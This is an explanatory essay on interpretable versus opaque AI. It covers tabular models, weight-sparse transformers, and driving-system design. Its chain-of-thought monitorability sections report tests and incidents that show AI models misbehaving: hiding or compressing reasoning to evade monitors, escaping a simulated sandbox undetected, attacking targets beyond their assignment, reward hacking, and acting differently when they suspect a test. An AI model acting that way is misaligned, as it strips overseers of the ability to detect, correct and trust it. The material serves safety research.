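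This is strong evidence against paying for COMPAS, but weaker evidence about opaque models in general, because the three rules matched a secret formula rather than a powerful learned model. Experts designed COMPAS by hand from surveys, and Rudin notes that its documentation suggests people could understand the formula if the company published it. Rudin also cites studies in which standard machine learning and interpretable methods were about equally accurate at predicting re-offending, across many definitions of it.

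Rudin and colleagues show the 1,365 best small decision trees for the same Florida data in an interactive display that users can browse. A court could then search them for one that also meets a fairness condition, without training a new model for each request.

### Recent benchmarks, and what the critics say

Opaque models for tables have improved since Rudin's first paper. TabPFN is a neural network pretrained on many tables. Given a new table and a case to predict, it answers without further training. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) reports that it often outperforms boosted trees and describes its processing as opaque. In *TabPFN-3* (2026), its makers report that the latest version beat every other model they tried on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets selected from 1,053.

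Readable models did better in an independent comparison. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) tested readable and opaque models on a public collection of tasks that involve predicting a number. The explainable boosting machine, a descendant of GA2M, outperformed XGBoost, a widely used package for boosted trees. TabPFN ranked higher still, with an average rank of 1.63, where 1 would mean first place on every dataset. The readable model did well partly because the researchers used an opaque model of the TabPFN type to find which combinations of inputs mattered, then gave the readable model four of them. An engineer could use an opaque model in the same way during development and deploy only the readable one.

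Rankings show how often a model wins but not by how much. TabPFN-3 gained 72 Elo points over its predecessor. By the usual formula, that means it wins about 60% of head-to-head comparisons, but the margin in each win could be very small. A hospital would need to know how many more patients one model would miss than another on its own data, which neither ranking provides.

The loss also varies from one table to another. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) concludes that additive models remain competitive on tables, particularly small ones, but lose performance where the outcome depends on many inputs acting together. If a drug is dangerous only for patients who are old, dehydrated and already taking another medicine, a model that adds up the effects of single inputs and pairs can only approximate the danger. *Beyond Black-Box Predictions* (2025) reports that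 NAMformer, a neural network that displays the separate effect of each input, predicted about as well as an opaque network of similar design. However, NAMformer doesn't show how it combines the inputs.

In *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023) accept much of Rudin's criticism but think she overstates it. They see no proof that Rashomon sets are usually large, or that large ones contain simple models. A task with many fine distinctions may need a decision tree too large to read. Even if a good readable model exists, a team may not find it in the time available. Crook and colleagues therefore consider development time alongside performance and explainability. They object that Rudin allows months for refining readable models but doesn't ask what researchers would achieve by spending the same months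 studying an opaque one.

The disagreement has since narrowed. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) grants that very complex neural networks dominate vision and language, and explains this by saying that these problems are not noisy. For example, the correct label for a picture of a chair is always "chair". This explanation works less well for language models, since many different words can follow the same sentence. Crook and colleagues suggest that predicting text well depends on many subtle patterns that nobody can state simply. That seems the better explanation, especially since developers have enough text for models to learn such patterns despite the noise.

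Simple models can perform nearly as well as opaque ones on some image tasks, but not all. INFORMS's *Amazing Things Come from Having Many Good Models* (2026), a report on a talk by Rudin, describes an opaque model that predicted breast cancer from mammograms years in advance. Rudin's team found that it relied heavily on differences between the left and right breast, and built a much simpler model around that comparison that performed nearly as well. The theory of noisy data applies here even though the input is an image, because whether a woman develops cancer years later is highly uncertain.

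Rudin's 2018 paper proposes requiring organisations that introduce an opaque model for important decisions to report how accurate the readable alternatives were. This would help however much accuracy readable models usually give up, because buyers could see the loss for the task at hand and sellers would have to make at least some effort to find a readable model.

### Language models with most of their weights removed

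A language model has no small set of meaningful inputs, so its designers cannot plot a separate curve for each input. Its neurons are hard to read because each one usually takes part in many unrelated computations. One hypothesis, called superposition, is that the network approximates a much larger one in which each neuron has a single role.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to train language models that don't spread one concept over many neurons. They trained small models on Python code, and after each training step they kept only the largest weights in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with a normal network and gradually kept fewer weights, until only about 1 in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron in such a model has only a few connections, which makes it harder for the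 model to spread a concept widely.

To measure readability, the researchers wrote 20 simple coding tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations, such as closing a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, an algorithm looked for the smallest part of the network, called a circuit, that could still do the task when everything else was frozen at its average activity. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted code equally well overall. When the researchers removed a circuit and left the rest of the network intact, performance on the task collapsed, which suggests that they had found the parts the model needed for it.

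The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and 9 connections, and works in two steps:

1. In the first layer, one neuron becomes active at any opening quotation mark. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head, which copies information from earlier in the text, uses the first neuron's signal to find the quotation mark. It copies the second neuron's value to the current position, and this makes the matching mark the more likely continuation.

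Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It measures nesting depth by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute this average and lead the model to close a nested list with too few brackets. When they tested this, the model made the mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. The checker at the hospital's triage desk would like to do the same kind of thing, predicting a failure by reading the design and then confirming it with a few tests.

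The evidence comes from very easy cases. The researchers chose only three circuits, all of which looked simple, and worked through them by hand, which took about a day each. Even so, the description of the bracket circuit leaves out parts of the network that contribute to the result. The quotation-mark circuit's four central components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, but the task uses only 9 of them.

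Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models, which are more readable, need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of the same ability. A developer with a fixed budget would therefore have to accept a much weaker model. Making a network of a given size sparser makes it more readable but less capable. Making it larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both readability and capability, but the researchers had difficulty keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They hope to build readable models up to the level of GPT-3, which dates from 2020, but consider it infeasible to train a frontier model this way.

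Finding a small circuit for one task does not show that the rest of the model is readable. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) therefore picked nonzero weights at random and tested whether a short description could capture when each one matters. They set a weight to zero, recorded where in a text the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a rule describing those places. A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%. The rule also had to work on new text.

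About 15% of the nonzero weights in the model from Gao and colleagues had a short description that reliably passed the test. In a second sparse model 9.6% did, compared with 1.5% in a dense model with the same architecture and training text. Sparse training clearly helps, but even in the most readable of these models, most nonzero weights have no such description. Many of the weights without one hardly affect the output. Among the weights with a large effect, roughly a quarter passed.

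Designers can get some readability while giving up much less performance. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim mention an earlier design that changed the arithmetic inside each neuron so that more neurons responded to a single recognisable concept, with no loss in language modelling. At the other extreme, the software Tracr translates a human-written program into the weights of a language-model architecture. The result is readable because somebody wrote the program, but it can do only what that person knew how to program.

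### Studying an opaque model afterwards

Developers can also train the most capable model they can afford and let researchers investigate it later. This avoids the drawbacks of sparse training, and it is the only option for models that already exist. In a common method, researchers record the activity inside a model and train a second network to rebuild that activity from a long list of "features", only a few of which may be active at once. They then look at the texts that activate a feature, give it a label such as "legal language", and switch it off to see what changes. In their survey of this field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that by mid-2024 such methods could extract features from models with billions of weights.

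Rudin's objection to explaining one model with another applies here, since the second network rebuilds the activity imperfectly. Gao and colleagues warn that a circuit made of such features may partly reflect the method that produced them. Crook and colleagues reply that Rudin's objection is strongest against methods that use only a model's inputs and outputs. Methods that use a model's internal structure can be faithful to it, and researchers can test whether they are. One group tested several techniques that highlight the important parts of an image, and some passed while others failed.

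Newer work stays closer to the original weights. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) replaces a dense table of weights W with the product of two sparse tables, W ≈ AB. A and B are linked by intermediate units, each connected to only a few inputs and outputs, so researchers can trace the units and switch them off one by one. The method reached the same fidelity as competing methods with less than 1% of the data. Yan and colleagues applied it to one table at a time in a model with 27 billion weights. They replaced all 48 of the main tables at once only in GPT-2 Small (2019), and had to adjust the new weights afterwards to make up for the accumulated errors.

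It is hard to say what percentage of a frontier model researchers had explained by late 2026, because counts of labelled features, traced circuits and described weights measure different things. Gao and colleagues credit earlier researchers with tracing circuits for a variety of behaviours in commercial models. But researchers have to apply that method to each prompt separately to get a clear picture, and it does not fully explain what the attention heads attend to. They can therefore explain parts of selected behaviours in large models, but not any frontier model as a whole. Barez and colleagues write that understanding has lagged behind capability, and that the gap may widen as models grow.

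A partial explanation can reveal a fault. Rudin describes researchers who noticed that a neural network for chest X-rays was responding to the word "portable" on the image, which identifies the type of X-ray machine and has nothing to do with the patient's lungs. That gave them enough reason to distrust the network. But the pneumonia team already knew of one fault in their neural network and how to repair it. They needed evidence that there were no others, which would have required an explanation of everything in the network that could affect a patient.

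## Should a lab give up readable reasoning for a more capable model?

Researchers cannot yet rule out unknown faults in a frontier language model by studying its weights, but people and other programs can read the chain of thought that most of these models write. A lab can often get more capability, or the same capability at a lower price, from a model that does more of its reasoning inside the network and writes less of it down. This trade-off became controversial in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

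### Why hard problems need written working

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called written reasoning a new and fragile opportunity for safety. The paper has some forty authors, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and several other organisations. They wanted developers to invest in chain-of-thought monitors, automated systems that read a model's reasoning and flag anything that looks harmful so that the developer can block or investigate it.

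Their case depends on the workings of the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all frontier models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a long list of numbers. The list passes up through a fixed stack of layers. At each layer, the model can draw on what lower layers computed for earlier tokens, but not on what higher layers computed. The output of the top layer determines the next token. The model adds that token to the text and starts again from the bottom layer.

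A result that first appears in a high layer can therefore reach a low layer only if the model writes it down. When each step of reasoning needs the result of the step before, a model with L layers can perform at most L steps in a row without passing through the text. If the model writes T tokens, the limit rises to about L × T. With 100 layers, that is 100 steps for an immediate answer and about 100,000 after a thousand tokens of reasoning.

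Korbak and colleagues concluded that a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory when a task is hard enough. They also thought that people can understand this chain of thought by default, though the architecture doesn't guarantee it. Models write ordinary English because they learned from human writing, but a model could in principle start using words with its own meanings.

Models also write down plans when the task doesn't require it. In experiments where a model exploited a flaw in its training task, its reasoning often contained phrases such as "Let's hack". Korbak and colleagues did not know how much of monitoring's success came from this habit and how much from models needing to write steps down. Training can change the habit fairly easily, but the limit on how many steps a model can take without writing them down changes only with the design of the network.

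A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can miss harmful acts that take little thought. In an Anthropic experiment from April 2025, described in Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), researchers gave two models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Following a hint takes little reasoning, so the models could do it without writing about it. These figures may also understate how faithful the explanations were. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava later showed that a hint can shape the written steps without being mentioned, and that for some models, more than half of the explanations counted as unfaithful were faithful by other measures.

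### How training can spoil the text

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever led to a good result. If the reward depends only on the final answer, training doesn't directly push the model to make its reasoning look good. If trainers also reward good-looking reasoning, the model may learn to write text that pleases the grader but no longer reflects how it reached the answer. Korbak and colleagues warned that rewarding a polished answer can have the same effect indirectly, since the same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer. Extensive reinforcement learning might also make the reasoning drift away from legible English, because a correct answer earns the reward whether or not anyone can follow the reasoning.

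OpenAI's policy is to avoid grading the chain of thought, but it accidentally did so while training several models before GPT-5.5. OpenAI reported finding no clear loss of monitorability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, an outside review, judged that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident raised about deploying those models. So a lab can lose readable reasoning by accident and may find it hard to tell whether it has.

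### Recurrent depth

Developers can also change the architecture so that the model needs less text. With recurrent depth, also called looping, the model produces each token in four steps:

1. The opening layers turn the text so far into an internal state.
2. A block of middle layers processes that state.
3. The model feeds the result back into the same block and repeats this a number of times.
4. The closing layers turn the final state into the next token.

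If there are a opening layers, k layers in the block and b closing layers, and the state passes through the block r times, the longest chain of unwritten steps becomes

a + r × k + b.

If a = 20, k = 60 and b = 20 (invented figures), one pass gives the 100 steps of an ordinary model and four passes give 280. The extra passes need no more memory for weights because the model reuses the same ones each time. According to Sify's summary of an explanation by the researcher Sebastian Raschka, looping adds computational depth without adding blocks, and the idea has been in the research literature for years.

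Each token now takes 2.8 times as much computing, so looping reduces the total only if the model can be smaller or write less. If the looped model solves a problem in 300 tokens where the ordinary version took 1,000, it uses 2.8 × 300 = 840 units of computing instead of 1,000. That is 16% less computing, but the monitor has 70% less text to read.

An ordinary transformer with 280 different layers could take just as many unwritten steps. A small, fixed number of loops therefore affects monitorability about as much as building a deeper network, which labs have done for years without much protest. The danger grows with the number of loops. It is greater still in designs where the model passes its internal state from one position to the next instead of a written token, which removes the limit on unwritten steps. Korbak and colleagues warned in 2025 that such models might not need to put any of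 their thoughts into words.

### The argument over Astra

On 1 September 2026 the technology publication The Information reported that Astra used recurrent depth. According to Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several of his colleagues accused the publication of causing undue alarm. They said that OpenAI had limited Astra's use of the looped design to keep its reasoning legible, which effectively confirmed that Astra loops to some extent. Pachocki promised to give more details of the architecture later. He expected chain-of-thought monitoring to become harder even without changes in architecture.

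Before Pachocki replied, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, called the design "potentially reckless". He pointed out that investigators had relied on the chains of thought to work out what happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face. Several other experts worried less about Astra itself than that competitors would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could follow the reasoning at all.

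The disagreement divided people who had signed the same warning. Constantin (2026) noted in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki was an author of the 2025 paper. So were Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who took part in the debate over Astra. The paper recommended that developers measure monitorability, publish the results in the system card (the safety document that accompanies a model), and explain there why they went ahead with an architecture whose reasoning people cannot monitor. It did not ask for a ban on new architectures. By that standard, OpenAI had to measure and disclose, and it did publish measurements that reflected badly on its own product.

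### What the tests found

OpenAI had introduced one of the measures in March 2026. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presents models' inability to reshape their own reasoning as reassuring for safety. In the accompanying study, researchers gave models more than 14,000 tasks with instructions about how to reason, such as answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" while thinking. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports success rates between 0.1% and 36.1%, with most models below 10%. GPT-5.2 once used a forbidden word several times, noted the mistake, and then used the word four more times.

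OpenAI got a very different result when it tested Astra on more than 13,000 such tasks. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, Astra followed 60.9% of the instructions when its chain of thought was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long. At that length GPT-5.6 Sol followed 16.1% of them, and GPT-5.5 Thinking only 1.7%. Astra also wrote much less reasoning in some tests when the researchers told it that someone was monitoring it.

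These figures show what Astra can do on request, but not how often it alters its reasoning unasked. OpenAI wrote in the system card that Astra could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, but that the evidence came largely from tests in which researchers had told the model to try. OpenAI had found no sign of reasoning hidden inside unrelated text, and inferred from this that the risk was largely confined to tasks that need less reasoning. This fits the argument from working memory, since a model that must write to solve a hard problem can hide its reasoning only by disguising what it writes.

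It therefore matters how hard a problem must be before a model has to write out its reasoning, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has estimated this. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which models had to solve mathematics problems without written working. Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). The best model tested earlier had reached only about 6 minutes. These times are estimates of how hard the problems are for a person, not of how long Astra took.

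Nobody knows what Astra's ability to do 40 minutes of competition mathematics without written reasoning implies about its ability to plan a data theft that way. Mathematics may be unusually well suited to unwritten reasoning, and a long attack on a well-defended network probably still needs more steps than Astra can take without writing them down. But the 40-minute limit allows many tasks that the earlier 6-minute limit ruled out. AISI also found that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, but they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. In May, *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, described how the foundations of oversight might erode. By December, AISI's researchers reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

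*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests.

### Did the architecture cause the decline?

OpenAI attributed the decline to Astra's greater capability. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical reading of the system card, the company denied that recurrent depth or direct pressure on the chain of thought was responsible. The critic found this explanation more alarming than recurrent depth would have been, because a lab can remove a loop from a design but not the capability it is selling. The critic also thought OpenAI had overlooked training data as a possible cause, since the data may now contain many descriptions of labs monitoring chains of thought. Raschka warned against assuming that looping hides Astra's reasoning, since no public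 evidence establishes that it does.

OpenAI gave a more detailed account in November. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) measured how well a model reasons without a chain of thought and how well it can control its chain of thought when told to.

Unwritten reasoning improved as the perplexity of the base model fell. The base model is the network as it stands after learning to predict text and before any further training. Its perplexity is

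exp( −average of ln p ),

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a better predictor has a lower value. Reducing this number is what pretraining is for, so any lab that builds a better base model should expect it to do more without writing. This supports Pachocki's prediction in September that monitoring would become harder whatever the architecture.

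The study also found that some architectural changes improve a model's ability to reason without writing out its steps. OpenAI may be right that looping did not cause Astra's decline, but a lab chooses its model's architecture, and that choice affects how much the model has to write. Hardly anyone outside OpenAI could run the test that would settle the question for Astra. It would require training versions with and without the loop to the same level of capability, then comparing how much reasoning each can do without writing it out.

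The evidence on reinforcement learning is mixed. The March study found that one common kind, which rewards answers that a program can verify, reduced models' control over their chain of thought by more than a factor of ten. In November Pachocki and colleagues reported that both reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase that control. Perhaps the effect depends on the type or amount of training. Developers can no longer assume that more reinforcement learning will keep the reasoning hard to manipulate.

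Pachocki and colleagues call both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability. The Russian business magazine Инк reports that in some trials from the same study, models with more control over their reasoning were no more successful at getting past a monitor. The researchers still concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as developers scale them up.

### The monitorability tax

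Earlier research at OpenAI reportedly found that a fairly small model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a more powerful model with a short one. The small model is easier to monitor because it can do less reasoning without writing it out, but it costs more to run. People in the field call this extra cost the monitorability tax.

A rough formula shows how large the tax might be. Producing one token takes about two arithmetic operations for every weight in the model, if we ignore the cost of looking back over a long text. For a small model with N₁ weights that writes T₁ tokens, and a large one with N₂ weights that writes T₂, the ratio of running costs is

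(N₁ × T₁) / (N₂ × T₂).

Suppose a model with 400 billion weights solves a problem in 1,000 tokens, and one with 100 billion weights needs 8,000 tokens of readable reasoning to do as well. If compute is proportional to weights times tokens, the smaller model uses twice as much. If it needed only 4,000 tokens, the two would use the same amount. Users would also notice a delay with the smaller model, because a model produces tokens one after another.

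This is cheap compared with weight-sparse models, which cost at least a hundred times as much to run as ordinary ones. But the lab also gets less for its money, because it can read only the small model's reasoning, and the weights are as opaque as before. A company that handles millions of requests a day may still be reluctant to pay double, particularly when its customers already complain about prices, as Kahn reports. It could pay the extra cost only where a mistake would be serious, such as for agents that can change software or move money, and use the cheaper model to answer questions.

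At the highest level of capability, no smaller model can make up the difference by reasoning for longer. To keep reasoning readable at that level, a lab has to release a weaker model or none.

Training might reduce the tax. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra stage that rewards a model when its chain of thought C is informative about its output Y. For a given prompt X, they measure this as mutual information,

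I(C; Y | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | C, X),

where H stands for uncertainty. If a reader who has seen only the prompt considers two outputs equally likely, the uncertainty is one bit. If the chain of thought then tells the reader for certain which of the two will follow, it has supplied that one bit.

The researchers tried the method on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, one through text compression, one through training against a monitor, and one through fine-tuning on synthetic documents. Monitorability improved in all three. The method puts pressure on the chain of thought, which OpenAI tries to avoid, but it uses neither a monitor nor labelled examples, so the model gets no reward for fooling a particular grader. The method still has a gap, because a chain of thought can predict an action perfectly without giving the reason for it.

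### Can other evidence replace the text?

Some people think that overseers depend too much on what models write. In another article, Инк reports that the technology blogger Simon Willison prefers detailed network logs, analysed with conventional tools, and thinks neither OpenAI nor Anthropic monitored its networks carefully enough. A log records what a program did, regardless of what the model wrote about it, but it can reveal a plan only after the model has begun to carry it out.

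Overseers could also look inside the network. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of models, trains small classifiers to recognise warning signs in a model's internal activity, which is harder to fake than outward behaviour. OpenAI says it is also investigating this kind of monitoring. But a classifier detects what its designers trained it to detect, so they have to think of the danger first. The pneumonia researchers faced the same difficulty with the neural network they rejected. Zack Korman, who runs a company that makes monitoring systems, still regards written reasoning as the most reliable sign of trouble, and compares it to malicious software that announces it is malicious.

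AISI's December tests suggest that monitoring actions alone is becoming less effective too. Researchers asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected version, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused in 64% of all its test runs. If it refused equally often in this version, it escaped undetected in about 16% of runs. AISI used a pre-release model with its safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. Still, a lab that gives up readable reasoning and plans to monitor only actions would be relying on a method that already misses more than it used to.

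Showing a monitor the model's reasoning does not always help it catch violations. Exame describes a simulated AISI test in which GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of violations by GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the complete chain of thought. A plausible explanation may have persuaded the monitor that a forbidden action was acceptable, or two closely related models may tend to miss the same problems. OpenAI gave neither the number of records nor a reason for the difference, so the size of the effect is uncertain. In other published experiments, monitors that read the reasoning found problems they had missed when they saw only the actions. A sensible precaution is to have one monitor judge the actions alone while another reads both the actions and the reasoning, and to investigate if either flags a problem.

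### Does a better-behaved model need less watching?

OpenAI could answer its critics by pointing to Astra's behaviour. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra triggered about half as many of the more serious warnings of misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. It was also better at resisting users who tried to talk it out of its safety rules and at ignoring hostile instructions hidden in the material it was working on. The system card concludes that Astra is less likely overall than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.

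A lab can weigh this benefit against the loss of oversight. If a model attempts something harmful in a share a of its tasks, and monitors miss a share m of those attempts, then harmful attempts go undetected in a × m of its tasks. Halving a makes up for a worse monitor as long as m no more than doubles. If Astra makes half as many attempts as Sol, and Sol's monitors miss 10% of them, Astra is safer only if its monitors miss less than 20%. Researchers can't get either number for ordinary use from tests in which they instruct a model to misbehave, and AISI's report has no figures for how often models leave things out of their reasoning in practice.

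The measurement of a may also be biased. If the warnings in OpenAI's simulation came partly from reading the chain of thought, a model that writes less would trigger fewer of them even if it behaved no better. Astra did worse in a different kind of test, run by AISI. In simulated cybersecurity work, it completed an attack on outside targets beyond its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. The rate fell substantially when the instructions stated that anything not listed was out of bounds. AISI could also tell from the reasoning that Astra had often recognised the limits of the task and gone beyond them anyway, which a record of its actions would hardly have shown.

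Overseers also need readable reasoning to judge whether to trust good test results. In November, OpenAI examined how often six models wrote that they suspected they were being tested. Depending on the model, they did so in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of the examined sessions from real use of OpenAI's programming tool. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would elsewhere. If it still suspected tests but stopped writing so, its scores would look the same and researchers would lose their main warning. In a September essay, OpenAI set the goal of models that hold human values whether or not they believe people are supervising them. Until developers can verify that a model has such values, they have to monitor its behavior, and its written reasoning is at present among the best evidence available to them.

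A lab that has to meet a limit on risk should therefore treat the loss of readable reasoning as a loss of evidence, and replace that evidence before it counts the gain in capability. This is harder for OpenAI than for a lab that never relied on readable reasoning. Pachocki and colleagues call monitorability a core pillar of the company's safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and say that so far they have relied on the chain of thought to provide it. If the chain of thought becomes harder to monitor, OpenAI has to find other evidence or restrict what the model may do.

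In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, as thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of them, Apollo Research, is placing a team of six inside the company for four months. The team will examine, among other things, the claim that monitors would detect the reasoning behind an attempt at subversion. Apollo will publish its conclusions. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

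## Is it better to build from separate parts or to train one system to do everything?

Engineers who cannot read what happens inside a large network can still divide the work among several components and read what passes between them. Makers of self-driving cars have argued for years about whether this is worthwhile, and companies that build products on language models now face a similar choice. In both industries, dividing the work gives engineers more places to test, but a poor division loses information the system needs.

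### Four stages of driving

A modular driving system, often called a stack, works in four stages. Perception turns sensor readings into a list of objects. Prediction estimates where each object will go in the next few seconds. Planning chooses a path for the car, and control turns that path into steering and braking. The following invented example shows how the stages might handle a cyclist riding towards a van parked at the kerb.

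| Stage | What it passes on | How engineers can test it | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | "Cyclist, 20 metres ahead, 4 metres a second" | Compare the list with objects that people have marked in recordings | The cyclist is looking over her shoulder |
| Prediction | Her most likely path | Compare it with the path she actually took | A less likely path on which she swerves |
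| Planning | A path for the car | Supply a correct list of objects and look for collisions or broken traffic rules | How close the second-best path came |
| Control | Steering and brake commands | Compare the planned path with the one the car drove | Nothing, since no stage follows |

The car can drive badly even if every stage passes its own test. If perception misjudges the cyclist's sideways speed by 0.3 metres a second, which may be within its tolerance, prediction will place her 1.2 metres off after four seconds. The planner, which engineers tested with correct lists, may then brake hard when she isn't swerving, or leave her too little room when she is.

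Training an end-to-end network adjusts all its weights according to their effect on the car's final action, so the network isn't limited to a fixed list of features. If cyclists who look over their shoulders often swerve, the network can learn to use the glance, even though no programmer thought to include it.

Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz (2024), in *Autonomous decisions*, described this choice in statistical terms. Both work at Mobileye, an Israeli company that supplies driving systems to carmakers. A system that must reduce the scene to a list of objects has a built-in error, called bias, because the list cannot hold everything that matters. A system without that restriction can fit its training data too closely and do badly in new situations, an error called variance, and it needs far more data to reduce that error.

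Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz used a calculation to illustrate how long it can take to reduce failures by relying on data alone. Suppose a million cars each drive an hour a day and fail once in a million hours, so the fleet has one failure a day. The failures come from 1,000 rare situations, each occurring once in a billion hours. To reach one failure in 10 million hours, engineers have to fix 900 of them. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz estimated that this would take around three years, assuming that every fix works and causes no new failure.

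Their own assumptions imply a longer wait, because new failures appear more slowly as engineers fix old ones. With k situations left, the next failure takes 1,000/k days on average. The waits from k = 1,000 down to k = 101 add up to about 1,000 × ln 10 ≈ 2,300 days, or more than six years. A fleet ten times as large would need less than eight months. The calculation doesn't by itself favor modules, because it applies to any system that engineers improve by fixing one failure at a time. Modules help only if their structure already covers some of the 1,000 situations, and as Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz acknowledged, nobody knows how such situations are distributed.

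### What the driving companies build

The self-driving company Waymo used to have many small models, such as one for detecting pedestrians and another for traffic lights. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls that approach "modular spaghetti" that nobody can maintain at scale. The company now prefers a few large models, so that data rather than "brittle human priors" determines what is relevant.

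Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a design with three large parts. An encoder built for fast reactions combines readings from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light). A vision-language model, which handles both images and text, interprets unusual scenes such as a burning vehicle on the road. A decoder uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and propose a path for the car.

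The decoder receives both embeddings, which are long lists of numbers whose meaning emerges in training, and readable information, such as objects and their attributes. According to Tsui's slides in *ML at Waymo* (2026), the vision-language model also passes on text, including rationales. Engineers train all the parts together, so an error in the final path changes the weights in the encoder too. A system with separate parts can still be "end-to-end", because the term can describe how engineers train a system as well as how they divide it. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov made this point in an interview quoted in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*.

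Waymo keeps the readable objects so that it can validate the car's decisions on the road, run simulations efficiently and grade the driving. Engineers who know what was in a scene can check whether the encoder found all of it. But the decoder also receives embeddings, so a correct list of objects does not prove that the decoder relied on it. Waymo therefore also has a separate layer that checks each proposed path and can reject it.

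Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that purely end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at the scale it operates. Axios observed that the standards Waymo recommends also favour Waymo, given its long head start.

Tesla trains one large network for the whole driving task. Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, said in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026) that a modular design is easier to debug but that its best possible performance is much lower. He gave the example of a large puddle. A rule may forbid the car from entering the oncoming lane, but if the road ahead is clear, driving around the puddle is the better choice. Driving is full of such small judgements, and he thinks programmers cannot write them all down. He also argued that fixing one fault in a modular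 system causes another, whereas a large enough network can learn from all the difficult cases at once.

In Elluswamy's illustration, a typical input is 30 seconds of video from seven cameras, which he estimates at about two billion tokens. The network has to turn this into two numbers, for steering and acceleration. It could easily learn a false connection, such as braking because branches are moving in the wind. Tesla's network therefore also produces readable outputs, including vehicles, traffic lights, road boundaries and explanations in words. If the car parks too close to another, engineers can check these outputs to see whether the network misjudged the distance.

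Such outputs can make learning easier as well as debugging. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz gave the example of an unusual farm vehicle, which cars encounter far more often at the roadside than directly in front of them. A network trained only on its own steering and braking learns little from the roadside sightings, because the vehicle didn't affect how the car drove. If the network also has to mark every vehicle, it learns from all the sightings. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz also pointed out that some of the hand-written code in an end-to-end system has moved into data preparation. Tesla, for instance, had to remove examples of human drivers rolling through stop signs from its training data, and a mistake in data-preparation code may be harder to find than one in the car's software.

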